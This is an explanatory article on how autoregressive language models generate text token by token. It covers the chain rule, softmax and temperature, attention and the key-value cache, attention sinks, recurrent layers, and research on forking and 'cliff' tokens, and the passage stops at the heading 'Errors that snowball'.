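# How earlier tokens constrain later text in autoregressive language models, and what interpretability studies show

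## How does a language model produce text one token at a time?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text, given the text so far. Large language models, the kind behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, compute those probabilities with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numbers (parameters) that are set during training. To write, the system picks one continuation according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Models that work left to right in this way, using their own output as input, are called autoregressive. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes them as the most common language models in use today.

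An autoregressive language model never revises a word it has already written, and the procedure has no step for drafting the rest of the text in advance. Its output still tends to be coherent, with pronouns that match the people they refer to, rhymes that work, and stories that end near where they were heading. Perhaps something inside the network organises this, for instance by representing a word several places before it appears. Or perhaps the model only estimates the next word's probabilities well at each step, and there is nothing more to describe. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have run experiments to find out.

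### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, often with the preceding space attached. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

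The prefix is everything before the token that the model is predicting, no matter who wrote it. When someone types a question into a chat window, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, any earlier conversation and the question into one string, and the model's reply extends that string. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the prefix, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. Generation stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Prefixes have a maximum length, which *Large Language Models* (2026) gives as 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an older open model. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

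Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any sequence of anything. It assumes nothing about language. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the consequence that some next-token predictor can reproduce every possible distribution over texts. That includes the texts of a novelist who outlines each chapter in advance. So the bare fact that a model outputs one token at a time can't tell anyone whether it plans.

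The rule also runs in the other direction. Suppose the probability of every complete text were available. To get the probability of a particular next token, one would add up the probabilities of all the complete texts that begin with the prefix plus that token, then divide by the total for all texts that begin with the prefix. The correct next-token distribution therefore already reflects everything that might come later. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, turn this into an exact correspondence between models that score whole responses and models that score one token at a time. In their notation, the score of token y after prefix s is

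q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

Here r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole response, and V sums up the value of all the continuations that the token leaves open, so a token can score well because of the text that can follow it. A token that ends the response has no V term.

The correspondence guarantees that the right next-token scores exist, but not that any real network computes them. Calculating them directly is infeasible because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that some distributions allow no efficient shortcut, assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory. They construct a distribution in which scoring a finished string is easy, but getting certain next-symbol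 probabilities right amounts to deciding whether a logical formula has any solution. An autoregressive model whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text cannot do that for every formula. The right probabilities are presumably easier to compute for ordinary prose, but how much of the future a network takes into account still depends on the network and does not follow from the chain rule.

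### From scores to a written token

The network's direct output is a list of scores called logits, one real number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and they sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The zᵢ are the logits. The number τ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses, and at τ = 1 it has no effect. Jurafsky and Martin work through the prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words:

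| Next word | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the leader, while a high one flattens the distribution towards equal shares.

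A decoding method then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same output, but according to Jurafsky and Martin that output is generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so at τ = 1 "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen. A real vocabulary contains many unsuitable tokens, and although each is very improbable, together they are sampled often enough to produce strange sentences. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a common compromise.

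The model adds only the sampled token to the prefix. If it samples "all" here, it then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next token. If it had sampled "your" instead, it would have predicted every later token from a different text.

### The network between prefix and scores

Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer. Most interpretability work, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), describes it as a set of parallel streams, one per token position.

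Each stream begins with an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model looks up for the token at that position. The lookup table has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary, and all rows have the same length, which was 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer. The model also encodes the token's position in the sequence.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 to 96 or more of them by the count that Jurafsky and Martin give in the 2025 draft of their textbook. A layer has two parts. Its attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, by a mechanism that the next section explains, and its feedforward block processes the result at the current position alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

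after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

after feedforward: x″ = x′ + Feedforward(x′)

The running sum at one position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the fourth token can't depend on the fifth, because when the model is writing, the fifth doesn't exist yet.

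At the end of the stack, a second table, the unembedding, converts the final hidden state into logits. It holds one vector per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state (the two lists of numbers multiplied entry by entry, then summed). Since the final hidden state is a sum of everything the layers have added, the logit is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head (the units that make up an attention block) and one for each feedforward block. Normalising steps between the blocks complicate the calculation, but the decomposition lets researchers estimate how much a particular component directly raised or lowered a particular token's logit.

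The model's parameters stay fixed while it generates text. Only the text and the vectors the network computes from it change between steps.

### Training on text that already exists

Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter, telling them the right letter whenever they missed. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, uses a similar task on billions of tokens. The network reads a real text up to some point and outputs a probability distribution for the next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". An algorithm then slightly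 adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss.

During training, the program supplies the true token at each position, whatever the network would have guessed. This practice is called teacher forcing. Blondel and colleagues point out that it follows from the training objective and isn't just an engineering convenience. The chain rule splits the probability of a real text into factors, each of which is the probability of one token given the real tokens before it.

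During generation, unlike in training, the prefix contains the model's own choices. A common criticism of autoregressive models is that the risk of error grows with each choice. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this criticism concerns how well a model carries out a plan and leaves open whether training taught it to make one. A model that has learned very accurate next-token probabilities could still make errors while generating text, and a program that checks the output and backtracks might correct them.

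Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more about teacher forcing. They test models on a graph where several separate paths leave a central start point and only one reaches the goal. The prompt lists the connections, the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the right path node by node. In training, every node between the first step and the goal is trivial to predict, because the model is given the node before it and only one connection leads onward. The first step is hard because it depends on where each path ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network learns the trivial rule and so loses most of the signal that could have taught it to look ahead. A transformer and Mamba, which has a different design, both failed on new graphs of the same kind. Training the network to predict several future tokens without showing it the earlier ones among them avoided the failure in some settings.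 The task is artificial, built so that each revealed token gives away the next, which seldom happens so completely in prose. The result is good evidence that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead where it is needed, but weaker evidence about how often that happens in ordinary writing.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on responses ranked by people or other models, and on problems with checkable answers. This training makes some responses more probable and others less. Blondel and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result under the usual reward-based objective. Each whole response's new probability is its probability under the earlier model multiplied by e to the power of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

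### An article and a noun

The example below shows how much one token can constrain the text that follows. Its prompt, "Someone who handles financial records is", comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), and a later section describes that paper's experiments. The probabilities are invented, and each noun counts as one token for simplicity.

| Continuation | Probability (invented) |
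|---|---|
| "a bookkeeper" | 0.50 |
| "a" + another noun | 0.20 |
| "an accountant" | 0.24 |
| "an" + another noun | 0.06 |

The model has to write the article first. Adding up the continuations that begin with each article gives 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 for "a" and 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30 for "an". Before the article, "accountant" has a probability of 0.24 of being the noun. Suppose the draw now falls on "an". The chain rule gives

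P("accountant" | "an") = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

and "bookkeeper", the favourite a moment earlier, drops from 0.50 to nothing. (Softmax never returns an exact zero, so a real model would leave "an bookkeeper" some tiny probability.) Had the draw gone the other way, "bookkeeper" would have risen to 0.50 / 0.70, about 0.71, and "accountant" would have been out.

Greedy decoding would produce "a bookkeeper" every time. With sampling at τ = 1, three runs in ten produce "an", and in those runs a random choice between two nearly meaningless words has largely determined the person's profession. At τ = 0.5, the odds between the articles go from 70:30 to 49:9. The probability of "an" falls to about 0.16, which alone makes accountants rarer in the output.

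In the table, the 0.30 probability of "an" comes from the probabilities of the nouns, mostly because "accountant" is a likely answer and begins with a vowel. The model produces the article first, but the joint probability of "an accountant" can be factored in either order. The probability of "an" times the probability of "accountant" after it is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. We get the same result if we start with the noun and multiply the probability of "accountant" by the probability that its article is "an", since 0.24 × 1 = 0.24.

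A network could give "an" a probability of 0.30 by forming an internal representation of "accountant" at the word "is", which then raises the score of "an". It could also have learned from its training text that "an" follows phrases about financial records roughly that often, and compute a noun only after the article has been written. Both networks would produce the same sentences equally often, so no amount of output could show whether a model had already represented the noun when it produced the article.

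## How does a written token reach the computation of later ones?

Suppose the model samples "an" in the bookkeeper example. The only new input to the next step is that token's number in the vocabulary. The model looks up the token's embedding, which is the same vector it would use if a person had typed the word, and this vector starts a new stream at the seventh position. At each layer, the stream takes in information from the six earlier positions and produces vectors that all later positions can use.

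### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has learned matrices that turn the hidden state at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions to work out how much to take from each, and what it takes is their values. For the current position i and a position j at or before it, the score is

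sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. (Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and dividing by √d compensates for that.) Softmax, the function that also converts logits into probabilities, turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in proportion:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both sums run from the first position to position i. An output matrix maps the result back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the attention block adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues pair the query matrix with the key matrix, which together determine where a head reads, and the value matrix with the output matrix, which together determine what it writes.

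Take a head with only two positions to read, whose scores are 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. If the two values are (3, 1) and (−1, 5), the output is

0.88 × (3, 1) + 0.12 × (−1, 5) = (2.52, 1.48)

When two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88, but the second still affects the result. Adding a third position with a score of 0 changes the weights to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With 1,000 positions at 0, the weight of the token that scores 2 drops to 0.007, and it would need a score of about 8.9 to get back to 0.88. So a head that picks one word out of a long text needs to score that word much higher than the others.

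The rule that j can't exceed i is called the causal mask. It matters in training, when the program feeds in a whole text at once and the model could otherwise use the next token to predict that same token. The program adds −∞ to the score of every later position, which gives that position a weight of exp(−∞) = 0. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a single pass over a text therefore yields valid hidden states at all positions.

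The score formula does not depend on a token's position. Without position information, a head in the first layer would give "dog" the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways that models supply this information. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. ALiBi adds a number to each score that depends on the distance between the two positions. Llama, Qwen and many other open models use rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position 7 is rotated by 7θ and a key at position 5 by 5θ, the rotations affect their dot product only through the difference, 2θ, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are. The angle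 θ varies between pairs, so some rotate much faster than others. Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so it changes how much a head copies from a position but not the vector it copies.

Gu and colleagues prove that when a text consists of one token repeated, a model with rotary encoding has identical hidden states at every position, because a weighted average of identical values is that same value. The model's output is therefore the same after the tenth copy as after the second.

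### The cache and the text

The causal mask prevents "an" from changing anything at the six positions before it. Their keys and values stay the same for the rest of the text, so the program saves them in the key-value cache. For each new token, it computes a new query, key and value at every layer. It adds the key and value to the cache, and it uses the query immediately and discards it.

The cache takes a lot of memory. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each produces four keys and four values per token. At 256 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, one token takes up 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured more than 100 MB for a conversation of 20 turns.

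The cache saves time, but it holds no information that the text doesn't already determine. The model's parameters are fixed, and each key and value comes from a fixed calculation on the tokens up to that point. A program can delete the cache, run the text through the network again and get the same cache back, provided that the arithmetic runs in the same order. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with greedy decoding, once with a cache and once without, and every token matched. This result follows from the transformer's design, so the test mainly confirms that real implementations match the equations.

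Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at their last token. These states are real-analytic functions of the network's parameters, which means that the difference between them can't be zero over a whole region of parameter settings unless it is zero everywhere. The settings at which two given prompts produce the same state therefore form a set with zero volume. Random initialisation misses this set with probability 1, and training doesn't move the parameters into it. The group also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states, working from left to right and trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. The theorem has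 exceptions, such as a model in which someone has given two tokens the same embedding. It also doesn't show that later layers can use the differences between states, which may be small.

The cache therefore contains no record of who chose a token or how probable it was. "An" produces the same keys and values whether it was the most probable token, a less probable one picked by sampling, or a word that a person typed. The cache has no separate record of plans either. If a model has an internal representation of the rhyme word halfway through a line of verse, it will compute that representation again when it processes the same text from scratch. Researchers can therefore study the model's internal states long after it wrote a text, as long as they have the text and the parameters.

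### One way up

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the dependence between layers and positions as

rᵢᵏ = hᵏ(r₁ᵏ⁻¹, …, rᵢᵏ⁻¹)

Here rᵢᵏ is the hidden state at position i after layer k, and hᵏ is the function that layer k computes. Each layer works from the output of the layer directly below, at the current position and all earlier ones. For a model with only four layers, the stream at "an" can read the following from the position of "is":

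| Layer at work on "an" | What its attention reads at "is" |
|---|---|
| 1 | the embedding of "is" |
| 2 | the output of layer 1 |
| 3 | the output of layer 2 |
| 4 | the output of layer 3 |

Suppose layer 3 is the first to produce a representation of "accountant" at "is". Layer 4 can read it at the next position, but layers 1 to 3 can't. The table omits layer 4's output at "is" because no attention head reads it. The unembedding converts that output into the logits for the article.

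The results of the top layers can return to the bottom of the network only as a written token, which carries much less information than a hidden state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 152,000, about the size of Qwen3's, conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. But the token enters at layer 1, so every layer can work on it. Written reasoning may therefore allow longer chains of computation than a single pass does (a later section covers the evidence).

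Information can also travel in stages as it moves up through the layers. One layer copies something from position 3 to position 5, and a higher layer copies it from position 5 to position 9. At every layer, information either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves to a later position through attention, so a 32-layer model has 5,984 routes between two positions three apart. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses these routes to put an upper limit on how strongly a token can affect a later hidden state. The paper multiplies the attention weights along each route, adds up the products, and scales the total by a constant. This bound treats the weights as fixed, although changing a token usually changes them too. It still shows that a small direct weight between two positions doesn't rule out a large influence through the positions in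 between.

### What sampling throws away

At "is", the invented model gave "a" a probability of 0.70 and "an" 0.30. Once the model samples "an", the text keeps no record of these probabilities. The next step starts from the token embedding of "an", which is the same whether the token had a probability of 0.30 or 0.99. Later steps also can't use the final hidden state that produced the probabilities, because no attention head reads it.

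However, the keys and values cached from the lower layers at "is" don't depend on which token is sampled next. If the network had formed a representation of "bookkeeper" there by layer 20, attention heads in layer 21 can read it from every later position, even if the text continued with "an accountant". Only experiments can show whether a model uses this trace of the rejected alternative.

### Why so much attention rests on the first token

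In trained transformers, many heads give most of their weight to the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call a token that attracts weight in this way an attention sink. In many models, the first token is a marker that the software places at the start of every text. In Meta's open Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads giving this marker more than 80% of their weight on average rose with model size, from 46% of 1,024 heads at 8 billion parameters to 73% of 5,120 at 70 billion and 78% of 16,128 at 405 billion.

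The attention weight on the first token moves very little information. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token's key is also short, but it gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, which has a long value vector. Otherwise the head puts its weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector, and in effect does nothing.

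Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no position holds anything relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks, and experiments support it. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, and no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that can switch the head off without a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better.

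*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for one simple task, which is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero at all other positions. A one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention that uses the ReLU function instead of softmax, so that its weights need not add up to 1, can solve the task without any sink.

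The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Under the causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so its hidden states are the same whatever follows. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with and without a fixed opening marker. The models without one used whichever token came first as the sink. When they removed the marker from a model trained with it, the sink vanished and the loss on held-out text rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

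Researchers disagree about what else sinks do. Barbero and colleagues argue that they stop the network from blending its tokens too much. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after enough layers the hidden states could become too similar to be useful. When they changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other hidden states if the opening marker was missing. They also found almost no sinks in small models trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many in models trained on longer texts.

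Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, think that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by drawing weight away from distant ones. When they trained models with 7 billion parameters and counted the loss only at positions at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens into the text, the share of heads with a sink dropped from 46% to between 1% and 13%. This doesn't fit well with the blending account, which predicts that long texts need sinks the most. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because the models that Barbero and colleagues trained on long texts were also trained to predict the early tokens in them. Both groups treat the sink as a way for a head to limit how much it adds to a token's representation, which is well supported, but the benefit to the network as a whole is still uncertain.

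### Windows and recurrent states

To save memory, many recent models don't let every position read all earlier positions at every layer. In a sliding-window layer, a position reads only a fixed number of the most recent positions before it, so the program can delete older keys and values. According to *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), a layer with a window of w tokens and vectors of length d stores 2 × w × d numbers, however long the text becomes. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers have such a window. Information from a token outside the window can still reach the current position through the other five layers, or in stages through tokens inside the window, whose own windows reached further back. Earlier research cited by Barbero and colleagues found that windowed attention works well only if the program keeps the first tokens of the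 text, which serve as the sink, in the cache.

Recurrent layers go further and store no list of earlier tokens at all. In a simple version called linear attention, the layer multiplies every entry of the new key by every entry of the new value, adds the resulting grid of numbers to a running total S, and discards the key and the value:

S ← S + kᵀv

o = qS

Multiplying a later query by the state S gives a blend of the values whose keys resemble that query. Because S has a fixed size, the tokens it absorbs interfere with one another more as their number grows. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes layers with a fixed-size state as more memory-efficient than attention but also more lossy. In tests reported in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), the number of associations a model could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state, while adding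 parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. Models trained directly on retrieval learned to recall a good deal, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably develop the same ability, so part of the shortfall is due to training rather than the size of the state.

A recurrent state, like a key-value cache, is a function of the tokens, so a program can rebuild it from the text. It also stays within its own layer and provides no route from the upper layers back to the lower ones. It differs from a cache in the kind of information that later tokens can get from it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on two hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5-4B has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1-3B runs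 both kinds side by side. After each model had processed some context, the researchers kept either the key-value cache or the recurrent state, reset the other, and then asked a question.

With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up an entry in a small dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero. When instructed to answer in a particular language, they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the cache. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could report that the requested language was French, but it said so in English.

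Resetting half of a model's memory creates a state that never occurred in training, which could account for some of the failures. In a second test, the group therefore combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves came from normal processing. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first context and its language came from the second. The effect is large enough to take seriously, although the tasks were small and artificial and the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

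However, the two mechanisms work together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers use to retrieve a fact. This is compatible with the dictionary result, because the recurrent layers in that test still processed the question despite having lost the context.

The recurrent state also produced false memories. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", and asked whether "sleep" was on it. The models answered no when they had only the cache, but often answered yes when they had only the recurrent state. In the latter case, they made the same mistake with "sunlight" after a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight".

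## How much can one token change the text that follows?

In the bookkeeper example, sampling "an" raised the probability of "accountant" from 0.24 to 0.80 and ruled out "bookkeeper". Researchers measure such an effect as the distance between the model's probability distributions over continuations with and without the token in the prefix.

### Measuring the difference

One common distance is total variation, which Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use for this purpose:

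TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they share no outcomes. For the four continuations in the bookkeeper table, "an" moves the distribution by 0.70 and "a" moves it by 0.30. If every exact text counts as a separate outcome, the distance is 1 minus the token's probability, whatever the token means, because choosing the token rules out all texts that begin differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. By this measure, choosing between "big" and "large" can change the distribution as much as choosing between "hotel" and "spaceship" in a story that begins "Billy woke up in a".

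Researchers therefore usually group continuations by outcome, such as the final answer to a question. Let p be the probability of token w after prefix s, and let A be any outcome. The rules of probability give

P(A | s) − P(A | s, w) = (1 − p) × [P(A | s, other) − P(A | s, w)]

where "other" means that the model wrote some token other than w. A token has a large effect only if the model could easily have written something else and the alternatives would have led to different outcomes.

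Most tokens fail the first condition. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, write over a million tokens of solutions to competition mathematics problems. They computed the entropy of each next-token distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens, so the most likely token had a probability above 99.8%. Writing that token there changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.002. Many other tokens fail the second condition because the alternatives are different wordings of the same thing.

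This limit applies only to tokens that the model samples. A person can insert a word that the model would almost never choose, and the text that follows may then be entirely different. In that case it makes more sense to compare the model's predictions after two versions of the prefix. *TokenSqueeze* (2025), a method for shortening written reasoning, does this when it rewrites a step. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P / Q), where P and Q are the probabilities of a continuation after each version. There are too many continuations to list, but the chain rule splits the divergence into one term per token. The method therefore follows a continuation, compares the two next-token distributions at each position, and adds up the differences.

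### Forking tokens

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls a token a fork if its effect exceeds a chosen threshold. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for forks in answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had the model answer a question with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they inserted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from there. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for places where the distribution of those answers changed abruptly. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

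The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and 27% to 32% of answers on each of three other sets of questions, two in mathematics and one of multi-step factual questions. It found at least one in 7% of short stories, which had to end in one of two given ways, and none in answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

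GPT-3.5 was asked to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer across continuations until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were less obvious. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

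Bigelow and Holtzman's group suggest that people usually have an intention before they speak, whereas the content of a language model's text is determined as it is generated. Someone who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" would not normally change the story to fit. But a fork is compatible with the model having represented later text in advance. In the bookkeeper example, "an" is a fork whether or not the network had already formed a representation of "accountant". A network could also represent two possible answers and leave the choice to sampling.

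Thirty samples per alternative give a noisy estimate. In the 2026 follow-up, Bigelow and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions, taking 200 samples per alternative, and 1,000 on two of the questions. Most of the jitter in the curve was sampling noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Apart from that noise, the curve stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp jumps at a few positions.

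Resampling takes so much compute that many researchers use entropy to find forks instead. Wang and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, above 0.672 in their data, "forking tokens". These include "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and pieces of formulas tend to have the lowest entropy. Lowering the temperature on the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it on the other tokens. Raising it on the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense.

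The group then trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but updated the parameters only from the top 20% of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, changed as follows:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.25 points | +0.83 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.21 points | +4.79 points |
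| Qwen3-32B | +7.71 points | +11.04 points |

Training on the other 80% alone made the models clearly worse. This is good evidence about where the useful training signal is, but it doesn't show that each high-entropy token is a fork. Entropy is only an upper limit on a token's average effect, measured as the KL divergence between the answer distributions after and before the token, averaged over the possible next tokens. A choice among five synonyms has high entropy but almost no effect on the answer. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty.

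Swapping tokens between two models gives more direct evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The original model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but a trained version chose the token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed strongly. With one trained version, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. In the opposite direction, about 29 tokens from the original model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. With a stronger trained version, it took about 280 swaps to give the original model the full advantage of training and about 173 to remove that advantage from the trained model. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. Accuracy changed gradually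 with the number of swaps, so the benefit came from many small choices rather than a single decisive token.

### Tokens that lead to wrong answers

For a problem with a known solution, researchers can estimate the chance of success after each token by sampling continuations and counting how many end correctly. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses these estimates to find "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower that chance, and describes training the model to prefer the ones that raise it. A token that lowers the chance often starts a valid approach that the model is less likely to complete correctly.

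In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens after which the share of correct continuations dropped sharply. They tested seven open models on 230 mathematics problems, sampling 64 continuations at each position. When Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092, for example, it wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there were wrong. The researchers then drew fresh samples from just before and just after the first such token in failed solutions. On one set of school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts that started before the token and 23% of those that started after it. These samples were independent of the ones used to locate the token, so luck in the first round can't explain the difference.

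Their classification of these tokens is less convincing. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs are classed as "deterministic cliffs", tokens to which the model gave a probability of about 99% or more. By the formula above, such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than about 0.01, yet the test requires a measured drop of at least 0.18. Sampling noise probably accounts for many of them. When the chance of success is near one half, a token with no effect would pass the test about 0.3% of the time, and a solution can contain hundreds of tokens.

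A model can also recover from a cliff. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one of these, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic.

### Errors that snowball

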